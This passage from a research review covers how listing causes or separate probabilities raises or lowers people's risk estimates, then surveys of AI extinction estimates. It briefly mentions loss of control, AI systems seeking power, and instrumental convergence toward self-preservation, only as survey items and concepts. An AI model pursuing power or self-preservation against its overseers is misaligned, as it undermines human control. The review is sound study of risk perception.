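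A description that is hard to process might increase concern about a dangerous event instead of reducing it. Song and Schwarz (2009) argued that people judge risk intuitively largely by familiarity, so unfamiliar things should seem less risky when they are easy to process. They tested this by varying how easy names were to pronounce. By their reasoning, a list of diseases with difficult names could make an illness seem more threatening. But "risky" can mean harmful as well as probable, so a complicated description could make an event seem both worse and less likely. Ratings of risk alone would not distinguish these two effects.

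The effect probably also depends on what readers expect. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) point out that people often judge ease relative to their expectations. A dense list of side effects may seem normal on a medicine leaflet but strangely complicated in a conversation. If so, we cannot tell from the number of items alone how much a list will lower an estimate.

### Imagining why a product might fail

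Thinking of examples can be harder than reading them. In *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012) found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail judged failure more probable than those who did not. As consumers imagined more reasons, the judged probability first rose and then fell.

Biswas and colleagues propose that each imagined cause makes failure seem more probable, while growing difficulty in thinking of causes makes it seem less probable. Suppose someone thinks of the strongest causes first, with support of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the possibility that the product keeps working has support of 10. Suppose also that the effort of finding causes reduces their total support by a percentage that grows as ideas run out.

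| Causes imagined | Total support | Loss from difficulty | Judged probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 6 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 15% | 36% |
| 5 | 6.75 | 30% | 32% |

The estimate peaks at 36.3% with three causes and falls to 35.6% with four, because the fourth adds too little support to offset the effort of thinking of it. These numbers are invented. The peak would come later for someone who knew the product well and could easily think of ten causes, so the turning point should vary with the person and the product.

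The fall is a reversed unpacking effect only if the estimate drops below what the person would have given without imagining any causes. In the example, five causes give a lower estimate than three, but 32% is still a rise if the person would otherwise have answered 20%. Biswas and colleagues show that adding examples can lower an estimate that a shorter list had raised, so a study that compares only one length of list with no list could miss a change in direction.

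Averaging also predicts a fall as people think of weaker causes. But if they thought of the strongest cause first, averaging alone would lower the estimate from the second cause onwards. In the table, average support falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2. An initial rise would require some later causes to be stronger than the first, or people to partly add and partly average. The combination of adding and difficulty explains the inverted U more easily, but the shape alone does not rule out these other possibilities.

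### Lists people read and lists they produce

The idea that people draw conclusions from their own difficulty with a task comes from research on memory. *Side effects may include* summarises an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which some participants recalled six occasions on which they had been assertive and others recalled twelve. Those who recalled six generally rated themselves as more assertive. Finding twelve was harder, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

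It can be reasonable to infer that an event is unlikely because examples are hard to think of. A mechanic who struggles to think of a fourth way an engine could fail has some reason to believe that there are few common ways, but a beginner who struggles has learned mainly about the limits of their own knowledge. When someone else supplies the list, the effort of reading it is even weaker evidence about the event. "Rain on Monday, Tuesday" and so on is tiresome to read because of how it is written, not because rain is unlikely.

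People who produce their own list also know why each item is on it. If their estimate falls, it cannot be because they inferred that the question covers a narrower category, or that its author chose weak examples for lack of better ones. Weak items could still lower the estimate, since the twelfth example someone recalls is probably less convincing than the first.

Self-produced lists can also raise estimates. People who listed the recipients of their Christmas gifts expected shopping to take longer, and people who thought through their expected expenses predicted higher spending. Gift recipients and ordinary expenses probably come to mind easily, so being reminded of them should raise estimates more than the difficulty of listing them lowers estimates.

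Many questions list a few examples and ask readers to think of more, as in "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". Readers may find this easy or hard. In their study of diverse lists, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.153) between how easily people said they could think of further examples and the probability they gave.

Some evidence also suggests that difficulty in producing reasons sometimes has little effect. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 128 and 135 participants. Participants gave two or six reasons for or against the truth of each news headline, and some in the second experiment had a 20-second time limit. Producing six reasons felt harder than producing two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible the headlines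 seemed. Judging credibility is similar to judging probability, so this result gives some reason to doubt that an inverted U will appear whenever examples become hard to think of. With samples of this size, the experiments may have missed a small effect.

Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) designed a way to separate the feeling of difficulty from the quality of the examples. Participants recalled 12 childhood events and judged how complete their memory of childhood was. The researchers told some participants that most people find the task hard. This gave them an explanation for their difficulty, so the researchers expected them to rate their memory as more complete than participants who were not told how others find it. The researchers told a third group that most people find the task easy, and expected this group to be especially likely to rate their memory as incomplete.

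The same method would suit the research on product failures. Researchers could ask all participants to imagine the same large number of causes, and tell only some of them that most people find this hard. If that information raised their estimates, the difficulty must have been lowering them. If people were instead averaging in weak causes, the information should make no difference, because the causes would be just as weak.

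### Difficulty and unusual examples

Unusual examples are often also harder to process. According to Winkielman and colleagues, things are easier to process when they are simple, familiar or typical of their category. "Cirrhosis" is a less familiar word than "cancer" and a less typical cause of death, so either property could be responsible when a list that includes "cirrhosis" lowers an estimate.

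Some of the earlier results are hard to explain by how hard the lists are to process. "Horses" is an easier word than "tarantulas", yet atypical examples such as horses lowered the average estimate in the 2001 experiment. Lists of diverse cities or illnesses should be less coherent than lists of similar ones, and so harder to process, but they received higher estimates.

Estimates of time raise a similar problem. People expected preparing for a date to take much longer when Hadjichristidis and colleagues mentioned undressing, which is not obviously harder to read about than getting dressed. However, difficulty may affect estimates of time differently from probability judgments.

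The second hidden-object experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues comes closest to separating the two properties. The same lists lowered estimates only in scenes where the objects were atypical, so the difficulty of the words cannot explain the result. A more general feeling of difficulty could still explain it, because a crosswalk is harder to picture beside a sink than beside a road.

Redden and Frederick found that estimates fell most for details that people could already think of easily, and such details are unlikely to be atypical. Difficulty and atypicality can therefore probably each lower an estimate without the other. Karmarkar and Kupor likewise suggest that several mechanisms produce the rises and falls that researchers have found with lists. It is less clear how much of the fall with unusual examples comes from difficulty, because neither the 2001 experiment nor the hidden-object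 experiments varied how hard the text was to read while keeping the examples the same.

An experiment could make the question harder to read with the methods that Song and Schwarz mention, such as less readable fonts or lower contrast between the text and its background. Some participants would read a list of typical examples, some a list of atypical examples and some no list, with half of each group reading clear print and half faint print. The groups without a list are necessary because faint print might lower estimates even when the question gives no examples.

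If atypical examples lower estimates only because they feel difficult, telling participants that the examples are hard to picture should shrink the gap between typical and atypical lists, just as warning people that a memory task is hard should change what they infer from its difficulty. On this account, faint print should also lower estimates for typical lists. If atypical examples instead replace better ones or dilute them, the gap should stay about the same whether the print is faint or clear, and after the warning. If both causes contribute, the warning would remove only part of the gap.

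## Pathways listed with their probabilities

The same list of pathways can raise or lower an estimate, depending on whether each pathway comes with its own probability. In Karmarkar and Kupor's flea experiment, naming seven kinds of flea made an infection seem more likely than naming one. A third group read about the same seven kinds, along with the percentage of people who caught the infection from each, such as 8% from the siphonaptera flea and 8% from the culex flea. The seven percentages added up to 58%, the total risk that all three groups had read.

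The 376 participants answered on a slider that showed no numbers, but the researchers scored it from 0 to 100.

| What participants read besides the 58% total | Mean perceived likelihood |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its probability | 47.9 |

Naming seven fleas instead of one raised the mean by about 5 points, but also listing a probability for each flea lowered it to 8 points below the one-flea mean. Karmarkar and Kupor call this drop the unlikelihood effect. All three means differed significantly from one another.

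Most explanations of the reversed unpacking effect do not fit this result. The list was complete, so it could not have led people to overlook a more common flea, and the names were all about equally unfamiliar. The length of the list cannot explain the fall either, because the list without probabilities was nearly as long and raised the mean. Karmarkar and Kupor propose that the low numbers prompt thoughts about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts more by averaging than by adding. They do not suggest that most people calculate the average of the percentages.

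### When an extra pathway makes an outcome seem less likely

The clearest error came in an experiment in which 308 people read about a constipation medicine. One group read that it gave 70% of people a headache by interacting with a protein. The other read that it gave 70.001% of people a headache, 70% through a protein called fibrin and 0.001% through one called keratin. The second pathway adds one headache for every 100,000 people, but the group that read about it gave a lower average rating (6.92 against 7.52 on a scale from 0 to 10).

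Participants did not misread 70.001% as a smaller number. When 201 other people saw only the total, their ratings for 70% and 70.001% did not differ significantly (7.27 and 7.44). The two groups in the main experiment also found the information similarly credible. The dud-alternative effect would suggest the opposite result, since contrast with the tiny pathway should have made the large one look even more likely.

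Splitting a risk into separate probabilities can lower ratings even when none of those probabilities is small. In an experiment about an allergic reaction to pollen, everyone read that the total risk was 86%. Dividing it into 46% from one pollen and "an additional 40%" from another lowered the average rating by about 7 points. The table shows this result and four other comparisons, all on sliders scored from 0 to 100.

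| Outcome and total probability | Pathways in the longer version | One pathway | All pathways with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction to pollen, 86% | 2 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Turmeric harms the immune system, 70% | 6 | 75.3 | 70.0 |
| Turmeric boosts the immune system, 70% | 6 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Medicine causes a headache, 58% | 9 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| Lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system, 96% | 21 | 79.3 | 54.3 |

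Karmarkar and Kupor included the good outcome to test for wishful thinking. If people were looking for reasons to play down a danger, seeing the probabilities should have lowered their ratings of harm but not of benefit. Both ratings fell, and the sizes of the drops were not significantly different. The effect also appeared in lotteries, where people with a 60% chance of winning gave lower ratings if they saw the separate chances of drawing a purple ball, a gold ball and so on.

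The turmeric experiment guarded against two misunderstandings. Participants had to confirm that turmeric would interact with only one protein in any person, so they had less reason to think several interactions had to happen together. They also read that some of the information would be irrelevant to the questions, which gave them less reason to assume the researchers wanted them to use every number.

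In a supplementary experiment, a small probability lowered the ratings only if it concerned the outcome people were judging. This is evidence against another possible explanation, anchoring on the low numbers, because an anchor should have lowered the ratings whether or not it was relevant.

### Thoughts and choices

To test their explanation, Karmarkar and Kupor asked 601 people to write down their thoughts while they considered how likely the medicine was to cause a headache. Participants then marked each thought as a reason why a headache was likely, a reason why it was unlikely, or neither. Those who had seen nine proteins with their probabilities marked an average of 16% of their thoughts as reasons why a headache was unlikely, compared with 10% in each of the other two groups. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 2 of the 5.4 points by which the probabilities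 lowered the rating.

The support for the explanation is therefore modest. Karmarkar and Kupor acknowledge that asking people to sort their thoughts into likely and unlikely may also have suggested to them what the researchers were looking for. The thoughts did not explain why listing nine proteins without probabilities raised the mean to 65.8.

In two experiments, people made choices based on the risks they read about. In the first, 1,000 participants read about vitamin B12 deficiency and could choose to see where to buy the best supplement. Of those who read that a deficiency harmed 96% of people through one protein, 50.5% chose to see it, compared with 43.5% of those who read about 21 proteins with probabilities of a few percent each. In the second, 511 people read about a 74% risk of infection and said how much protective lemongrass they would buy at $1 a gram. Those who read about nine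 fleas, each with its own probability, would buy an average of about 6.9 grams, compared with about 7.6 grams for those who read about one flea.

Both differences were in the predicted direction but only moderately reliable (p = .026 and p = .024), and Karmarkar and Kupor had not preregistered the vitamin experiment. The effect on choices was also much smaller than the effect on ratings. In the vitamin experiment, the list lowered the average rating by 25 points but lowered the share of people who wanted to know more by only 7 percentage points.

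### A few very low answers

In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original data to find out whether the average fell because everyone gave slightly lower answers or because a few people gave much lower ones. In eight of the 13 experiments, the answers from people who saw the separate probabilities formed distinct clusters, with most near the total and a small proportion very low. The researchers ranked each group's answers from lowest to highest and compared the groups at each point. The gaps were largest among the lowest 10% to 30% of answers and shrank or vanished higher up.

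A small share of people averaging the seven probabilities, instead of adding them, could explain the result of the flea experiment. Averaging gives 58/7, or 8.3%. If one person in six answered about 8 and the others gave a mean answer of 56.2, like the people who read about one flea, the overall mean would be 48.2, almost exactly what Karmarkar and Kupor found. This mixture would also produce a standard deviation of about 21 points, which matches what they found with seven probabilities, compared with about 11 points with one flea.

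People can also reach a very low answer without averaging. Someone might take "8% of people get this infection" to mean 8% of the 58%, which is less than 5%. Another reader might think 58% is the chance of a bite that could cause an infection, so the chance of becoming ill must be lower. People may also miss the total or never see it. According to Ingendahl and colleagues, the longer version did not state the total in five of the original experiments, and in two more the total appeared only on an earlier page.

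Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Among the 192 people they analysed, 84% of those who had read about one flea mentioned the 58% total, compared with 61% of those who had seen seven probabilities. Seeing the separate probabilities changed ratings greatly among people who did not mention the total (d = 1.17) but not significantly among those who did (d = 0.10). Some people said they had averaged the probabilities. Others had used outside knowledge, for example that some infections go unreported, which is sensible in ordinary life but was not part of the task.

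These explanations came after the ratings, so some people may have made up a justification for a low rating they had reached in another way. Ingendahl and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiment on thoughts has a similar problem. It found that 77% of participants had listed no thoughts about why a headache was unlikely, and that the effect disappeared without the roughly 5% who had listed only such thoughts. But Karmarkar and Kupor would expect those 5% to give low ratings, so leaving them out shows that the effect depended on a small group without showing that the group had miscalculated.

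In another experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked participants both how likely people were to get the infection "from a specific flea" and how likely they were to get it "from any type of flea". The separate probabilities strongly affected the first answer, where a low number is reasonable, but did not affect the second. This suggests that some people who see only the question about the total may answer the question about a specific flea instead. Asking both questions together could also have helped, because the contrast makes it obvious that the second calls for a total.

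### Charts and practice sums

If people give low answers because they misunderstand the numbers, making the numbers easier to understand should raise their answers. Ingendahl and colleagues tried two aids, a pie chart with a slice for each pathway and a practice sum that participants did before they read about the infection or the allergy. The sum described a town where 74% of people own exactly one car (8% own a Ford, 11% own a Honda, and so on), and participants had to work out how likely people in the town were to own a car.

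The table gives the size of the unlikelihood effect (Cohen's d) with and without each aid.

| Question | No aid | Pie chart | Practice sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from seven kinds of flea, 58% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Harm from a lack of vitamin B12 through 21 proteins, 96% | 1.39 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Allergic reaction to two kinds of pollen, 86% | 0.85 | Not tested | 0.37 |

For the flea question, the figures come from separate experiments run a few days apart, each with nearly 400 people, so the groups might have differed in other ways. For the other two questions, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the aid or not. Those comparisons are more trustworthy, and a clear effect remained in both.

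The pie chart probably helped less with vitamin B12 because the longer version never stated the total and a pie with 21 slices is hard to read. Of the 188 people who saw the 21 probabilities, only 8 could say afterwards that they added up to 96%. Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that the effect was unusually large in this experiment because the total was so high. The missing total may matter at least as much, since anyone who wanted the right answer had to add 21 numbers.

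The pollen result is harder to attribute to poor arithmetic, because the question stated the total of 86% and the only sum was 46 plus 40. The effect persisted after a practice sum, and it shrank but did not disappear when Ingendahl and colleagues also excluded people who had forgotten the total or got the practice sum wrong. The pollen answers in the original experiment had not formed a separate low cluster either. Part of the effect may therefore come from a smaller shift in many people's answers, as Karmarkar and Kupor proposed. However, a small group of people who averaged 46% and 40% to get 43% could be hard to see, because answers to this question varied widely even with one pollen.

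Ingendahl and colleagues also suggest that separate probabilities could change how people use a slider without numbers. Some participants complained that they were aiming for 58% and could not tell where it was. People who agree that the risk is 86% could still disagree about how close that is to "Extremely likely". Asking for a percentage instead would help distinguish a change in belief from a change in how people use the scale, but it would also make it easier to copy the stated total.

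### Averaging other people's numbers

People average probabilities in other settings too, often for good reason. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found that people usually average two advisers' forecasts when both are numbers. When both advisers say that an event is "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes a stock market example in which most people who saw two forecasts of a 60% to 69% chance that a stock would rise thought 60% to 69% was right. After two forecasts that a rise was "rather likely", many thought it was "quite likely" or "very likely".

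The flea experiment had a similar pattern. Seven causes described only in words seemed to add up, as support theory would predict, while seven causes with numbers did not. Averaging is a reasonable way to combine two advisers' estimates, because both are estimating the probability of the same event. If they rely on the same information, the second 60% adds nothing to the first. But the probabilities of separate pathways are parts of a total, so their average depends on how many parts it is divided into. Splitting 58% into seven parts gives an average of about 8%, and splitting it into 58 parts gives 1%, although the total risk is the same.

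People may rarely consider whether the numbers they are combining are forecasts of the same event or probabilities of separate pathways. Strueder and Windschitl report that earlier research suggests people often pay little attention to whether forecasts are independent, even when the forecasts come from advisers. Because averaging often works for forecasts, people could easily carry the habit over to pathways, where it does not work.

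Averaging also affects judgments about several harms. In eight studies with 5,152 participants, Mourali and Yang (2023, *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*) found that adding an unlikely side effect to a likely one made a medicine seem less risky and people more willing to take it. Their slides, *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, describe one experiment in which some people read that a medicine had a 30% chance of causing abdominal pain, and others read that it also had a 1% chance of causing blurry vision. The chance of at least one side effect cannot be lower in the second case, and if the two effects are independent it is 30.7%.

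Mourali and Yang think people sort the numbers into rough categories, such as "high risk" for 30% and "low risk" for 1%, and then average the categories. The effect disappeared when one side effect was extremely likely, when the task required people to use the exact numbers, and when a graph made clear that the risks add up. One such graph stacked the bar for the small risk on top of the bar for the large one.

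Their results are somewhat at odds with the idea that a few people make large mistakes. The University of Calgary's *Haskayne researcher finds better ways to communicate a medication's risks* (2022) reports that people's skill with numbers did not seem to matter, and that people across the board rated the medicine with both side effects slightly lower. But the two kinds of judgment may differ. Overall risk depends on how bad the side effects are as well as how probable they are, so it leaves more room for a general impression than a question with a stated answer of 58%. Ingendahl and colleagues did not test whether people who are good with numbers avoid the unlikelihood effect.

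### Showing the total

Karmarkar and Kupor advise health officials who want to convey that a risk is high to emphasise its total probability instead of listing every cause. Ingendahl and colleagues recommend presenting the separate probabilities clearly or leaving them out. Real messages often do neither. For example, a factsheet on Alzheimer's disease from the US National Institutes of Health gave separate probabilities for carrying genes associated with the disease, but no total. When Karmarkar and Kupor tested its exact wording, people who read it gave lower estimates than people who read an adapted version with only the total.

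Stating the total somewhere in the text is not enough. Participants in the flea, pollen and headache experiments all saw the total, and the average answer still fell. Two of the lottery experiments included a sentence that began "Adding up the total probabilities", but some people still gave very low answers. The results with charts and practice sums suggest that readers need to see how the parts make up the total. A stacked bar labelled with the total shows this, and a writer can do the same in words by giving the total first and then explaining that the listed probabilities are shares of it.

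The experiments were simpler than most real risks in two ways. First, their lists were complete. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam has a 12% chance of failing over its lifetime: 4% from a flood, 3% from a faulty gate, 2% from an earthquake and 3% from anything else. If the engineer reports figures only for the three named causes, a reader who averages them will answer 3%, and a reader who correctly adds them will still answer only 9%. Giving "anything else" its own number prevents the second error, and stating the total of 12% makes the first less likely.

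Second, each person in the experiments could be harmed through only one pathway, so adding the probabilities gave the right answer. When pathways can occur together, the sum is too high. For example, two independent pathways with a probability of 50% each give a 75% overall probability of harm, not 100%. Readers cannot work out the overall probability from such a list unless they know how the pathways are related, which is another reason for the writer to state it.

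Separate probabilities can also calm people. In UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers, the Less Fearful*, Karmarkar says that specific information on probabilities "can help alleviate fear of negative outcomes". That could be useful if people overestimate a danger. In the flea experiment, though, people who read about one flea already gave a mean estimate close to the stated 58%, and the separate probabilities moved the mean further from it. Some readers may be calmer only because they missed the total or averaged its parts, and so misunderstood the risk.

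## Surveys and experiments on the probability of AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have compared people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with and without a list of ways it could happen. Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments on the unlikelihood effect, for instance, were about infections, medicines and lotteries. The closest evidence comes from surveys that varied one phrase in a question about human extinction, and from studies that measured people's views before and after a talk or reading material.

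### Naming loss of control

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

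| Cause and time limit in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents gave higher answers to the question that named loss of control than to the broader question. The 2022 survey had the same medians and a similar gap between the means (20.5% against 15.7%), although only about 150 people answered each version. Based on the reported standard deviations, the 2023 gap of 3.2 points was about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small (about 0.13 standard deviations).

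The higher answer is hard to justify, because losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could end in extinction. Someone could also use AI to design a lethal virus. Giving the narrower event a higher probability resembles the error in the Linda problem.

Naming the cause may have increased its support, as support theory would suggest. Some researchers may also have read the question as "if humans cannot control AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?", and a higher answer to that question would be reasonable.

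This comparison does not test unpacking, because the question about control had no catch-all. A lower answer to that question would have been correct, so the comparison could not have revealed a reversed effect. Loss of control is also probably a typical example of how AI could cause extinction, though AI Impacts did not ask participants to rate how typical it is. A proper test would compare "future AI advances" with "human inability to control AI systems, or any other result of future AI advances".

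The outcome is also a short list, extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment". None of the three versions asked about extinction alone, so the survey cannot show how much adding disempowerment changes the answers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". The latest available figures therefore describe opinion in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, rather than current opinion.

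### Jobs that machines might take last

Another result from the 2023 survey may show an effect of thinking about examples. Some researchers predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others predicted the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap is puzzling because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

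Before answering the question about all occupations, researchers considered four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but suggest thinking through specific examples may have shifted the forecasts.

If so, the shift was not necessarily an error. Full automation cannot happen until machines master even the hardest occupation, whereas a death from disease requires only one disease. The questions also differed in other ways. For instance, only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

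### Time limits, answer formats and respondents

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question lowered the mean by 1.8 points and left the median at 5%. A lower answer is correct because the time limit excludes later extinctions. But the drop was only about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Perhaps most researchers who expected a catastrophe already expected it within a century.

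The answer format may matter more. In a separate question, participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, below the 14% to 19% for the three extinction questions. It should have been at least as high, because the question assumed that such machines would exist and "extremely bad" also covers other disasters.

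One possible reason is the pull towards an even split that Fox and Rottenstreich found among people who know little. Suppose a researcher gives a weight of 80% to their own estimate of 5% and a weight of 20% to an even split. If the possibilities are "extinction" and "no extinction", the answer is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. With five outcomes, it is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. The median was 5% in both formats, though, so this pull probably affected only some researchers. The example in brackets could also have lowered the mean, if it led researchers to count only outcomes as bad as extinction.

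Karger and colleagues found a much larger change in a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. A drop of that size would turn 5% into less than one in a million. The people who gave the very low estimates had first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

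This was not an unpacking effect, because lightning is not a way for AI to cause extinction. The examples showed what small probabilities look like, and the new format made them easier to express. Both changed at once, so the study cannot show which one mattered.

AI Impacts doubts that its survey respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller, since someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not, although they have presumably had more chances to compare extinction with other rare events. These points are reasonable, but they don't show what the researchers would have answered in the "1 in X" format.

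Estimates can also differ greatly depending on who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar describe a tournament the institute held in 2022 for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The two groups' views hardly converged, even after a structured debate.

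For a smaller disaster, the order was the opposite, with superforecasters giving a higher median probability than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. An estimate for "AI catastrophe" therefore means little without a definition, and comparing two surveys that define it differently cannot show how listing pathways affects the estimate.

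### Questions that name the danger and questions that don't

Most public polls ask for likelihoods in words instead of percentages. In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 US adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These answers are consistent, unlike those to AI Impacts' question about control, because people could lose control of AI without being destroyed by it.

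The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in September 2026, about two thirds of respondents in another US poll warned of a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. This does not establish that concern rose by more than ten points in a year, because someone who puts the risk at 10% might call it moderate but not "somewhat likely".

Far fewer people mention AI when the question does not name it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that about 7% of the American and 11% of the Dutch respondents included AI. People answering an open question give the dangers they think of unaided, whereas a list lets them choose dangers they had never considered. If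 people think of AI so rarely, naming it in a question about extinction from any cause could raise estimates, as naming "a hung jury" did in the trial problem.

AI researchers also seldom mention extinction unprompted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

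O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and leaves out their other concerns. But their result does not contradict the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Their question also does not show which pathways researchers think of when asked about extinction. To find that out, a survey would have to ask them to list ways in which AI could cause it.

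### Talks, readings and stories

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to comparing people's answers with and without an account of the danger. In March 2026, 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after a public event at Harvard University. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then led a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

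The question about extinction followed AI Impacts' broad wording, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, since 61% of people did not change their answer.

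| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Those who already knew the arguments changed their estimates least, which fits the idea that a description raises an estimate by supplying possibilities people had not considered. It also fits ordinary persuasion, in which new arguments have more effect than familiar ones. The fall among experts came from only two people.

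The event had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares also changed far more than the wording of a question, since the audience heard an hour of reasons, objections and answers. Even a large rise in the audience's estimates would not show that naming the same pathways in a survey question raises estimates.

The audience's median before the event was also unusually high, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already. The seven ranges may have added to the difference, because someone with no idea might choose the middle one, 40–60%.

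Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did randomly assign people to different texts. The 111 participants worked or studied in AI, and each received one of four readings:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that summarised fears about AI's goals
- Bill Joy's warning about technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
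- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of any reading. The vivid scenario and the *WIRED* article had similar results.

This is some evidence that a vivid scenario does not greatly change experts' minds, but weak evidence that it has no effect. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading to the last part of the survey, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change. A shift from 5% to 3% would also not show up on a five-point agreement scale. And estimates could have dropped, because some readers found their text unconvincing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

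A story can also affect how close a danger feels without changing how probable it seems. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote stories about policy risks with an AI system that adapted them to each person's life. The experiments compared these stories with a fixed one. The adapted stories made distant risks feel closer, but the experiments did not separate the effect of personal detail from that of the starting scenario or of helping to write the story.

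### What a direct test would need

A direct test would change only the list of example pathways in the question and keep the outcome, time limit and answer format the same. One randomly chosen group would judge the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with no examples. A second group would read the same question with typical pathways listed, and a third with atypical ones. Both lists would end with "or in any other way", and participants would later say whether an unlisted pathway counted, to check that they had understood the question.

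Above all, the researchers would need typicality ratings from the same population as the participants, and none of these studies collected them. What seems typical to a specialist may seem strange to others, even within AI. Field found that 63% of participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers judged seeking power the least likely of 11 traits that advanced AI systems might have by 2043. A pathway that begins with an AI system seeking power could therefore seem typical to a safety researcher but atypical to many other AI researchers.

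Separating the effect of typicality from the effect of support would require participants to rate how well each pathway represents the ways AI could cause extinction and, separately, how probable it is. Ratings of concern can't replace these ratings. In the same survey, 86% of researchers thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, but false information is probably a poor example of a way for AI to cause extinction.

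The test would also need many more people than the early experiments had. In the 2001 experiment, atypical examples cut the odds by more than a third. The same proportional cut would lower an answer of 16% to about 11%, and one of 5% to about 3%. Answers to AI Impacts' broad question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so researchers would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in the mean.

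## Published accounts of AI catastrophe and their readers

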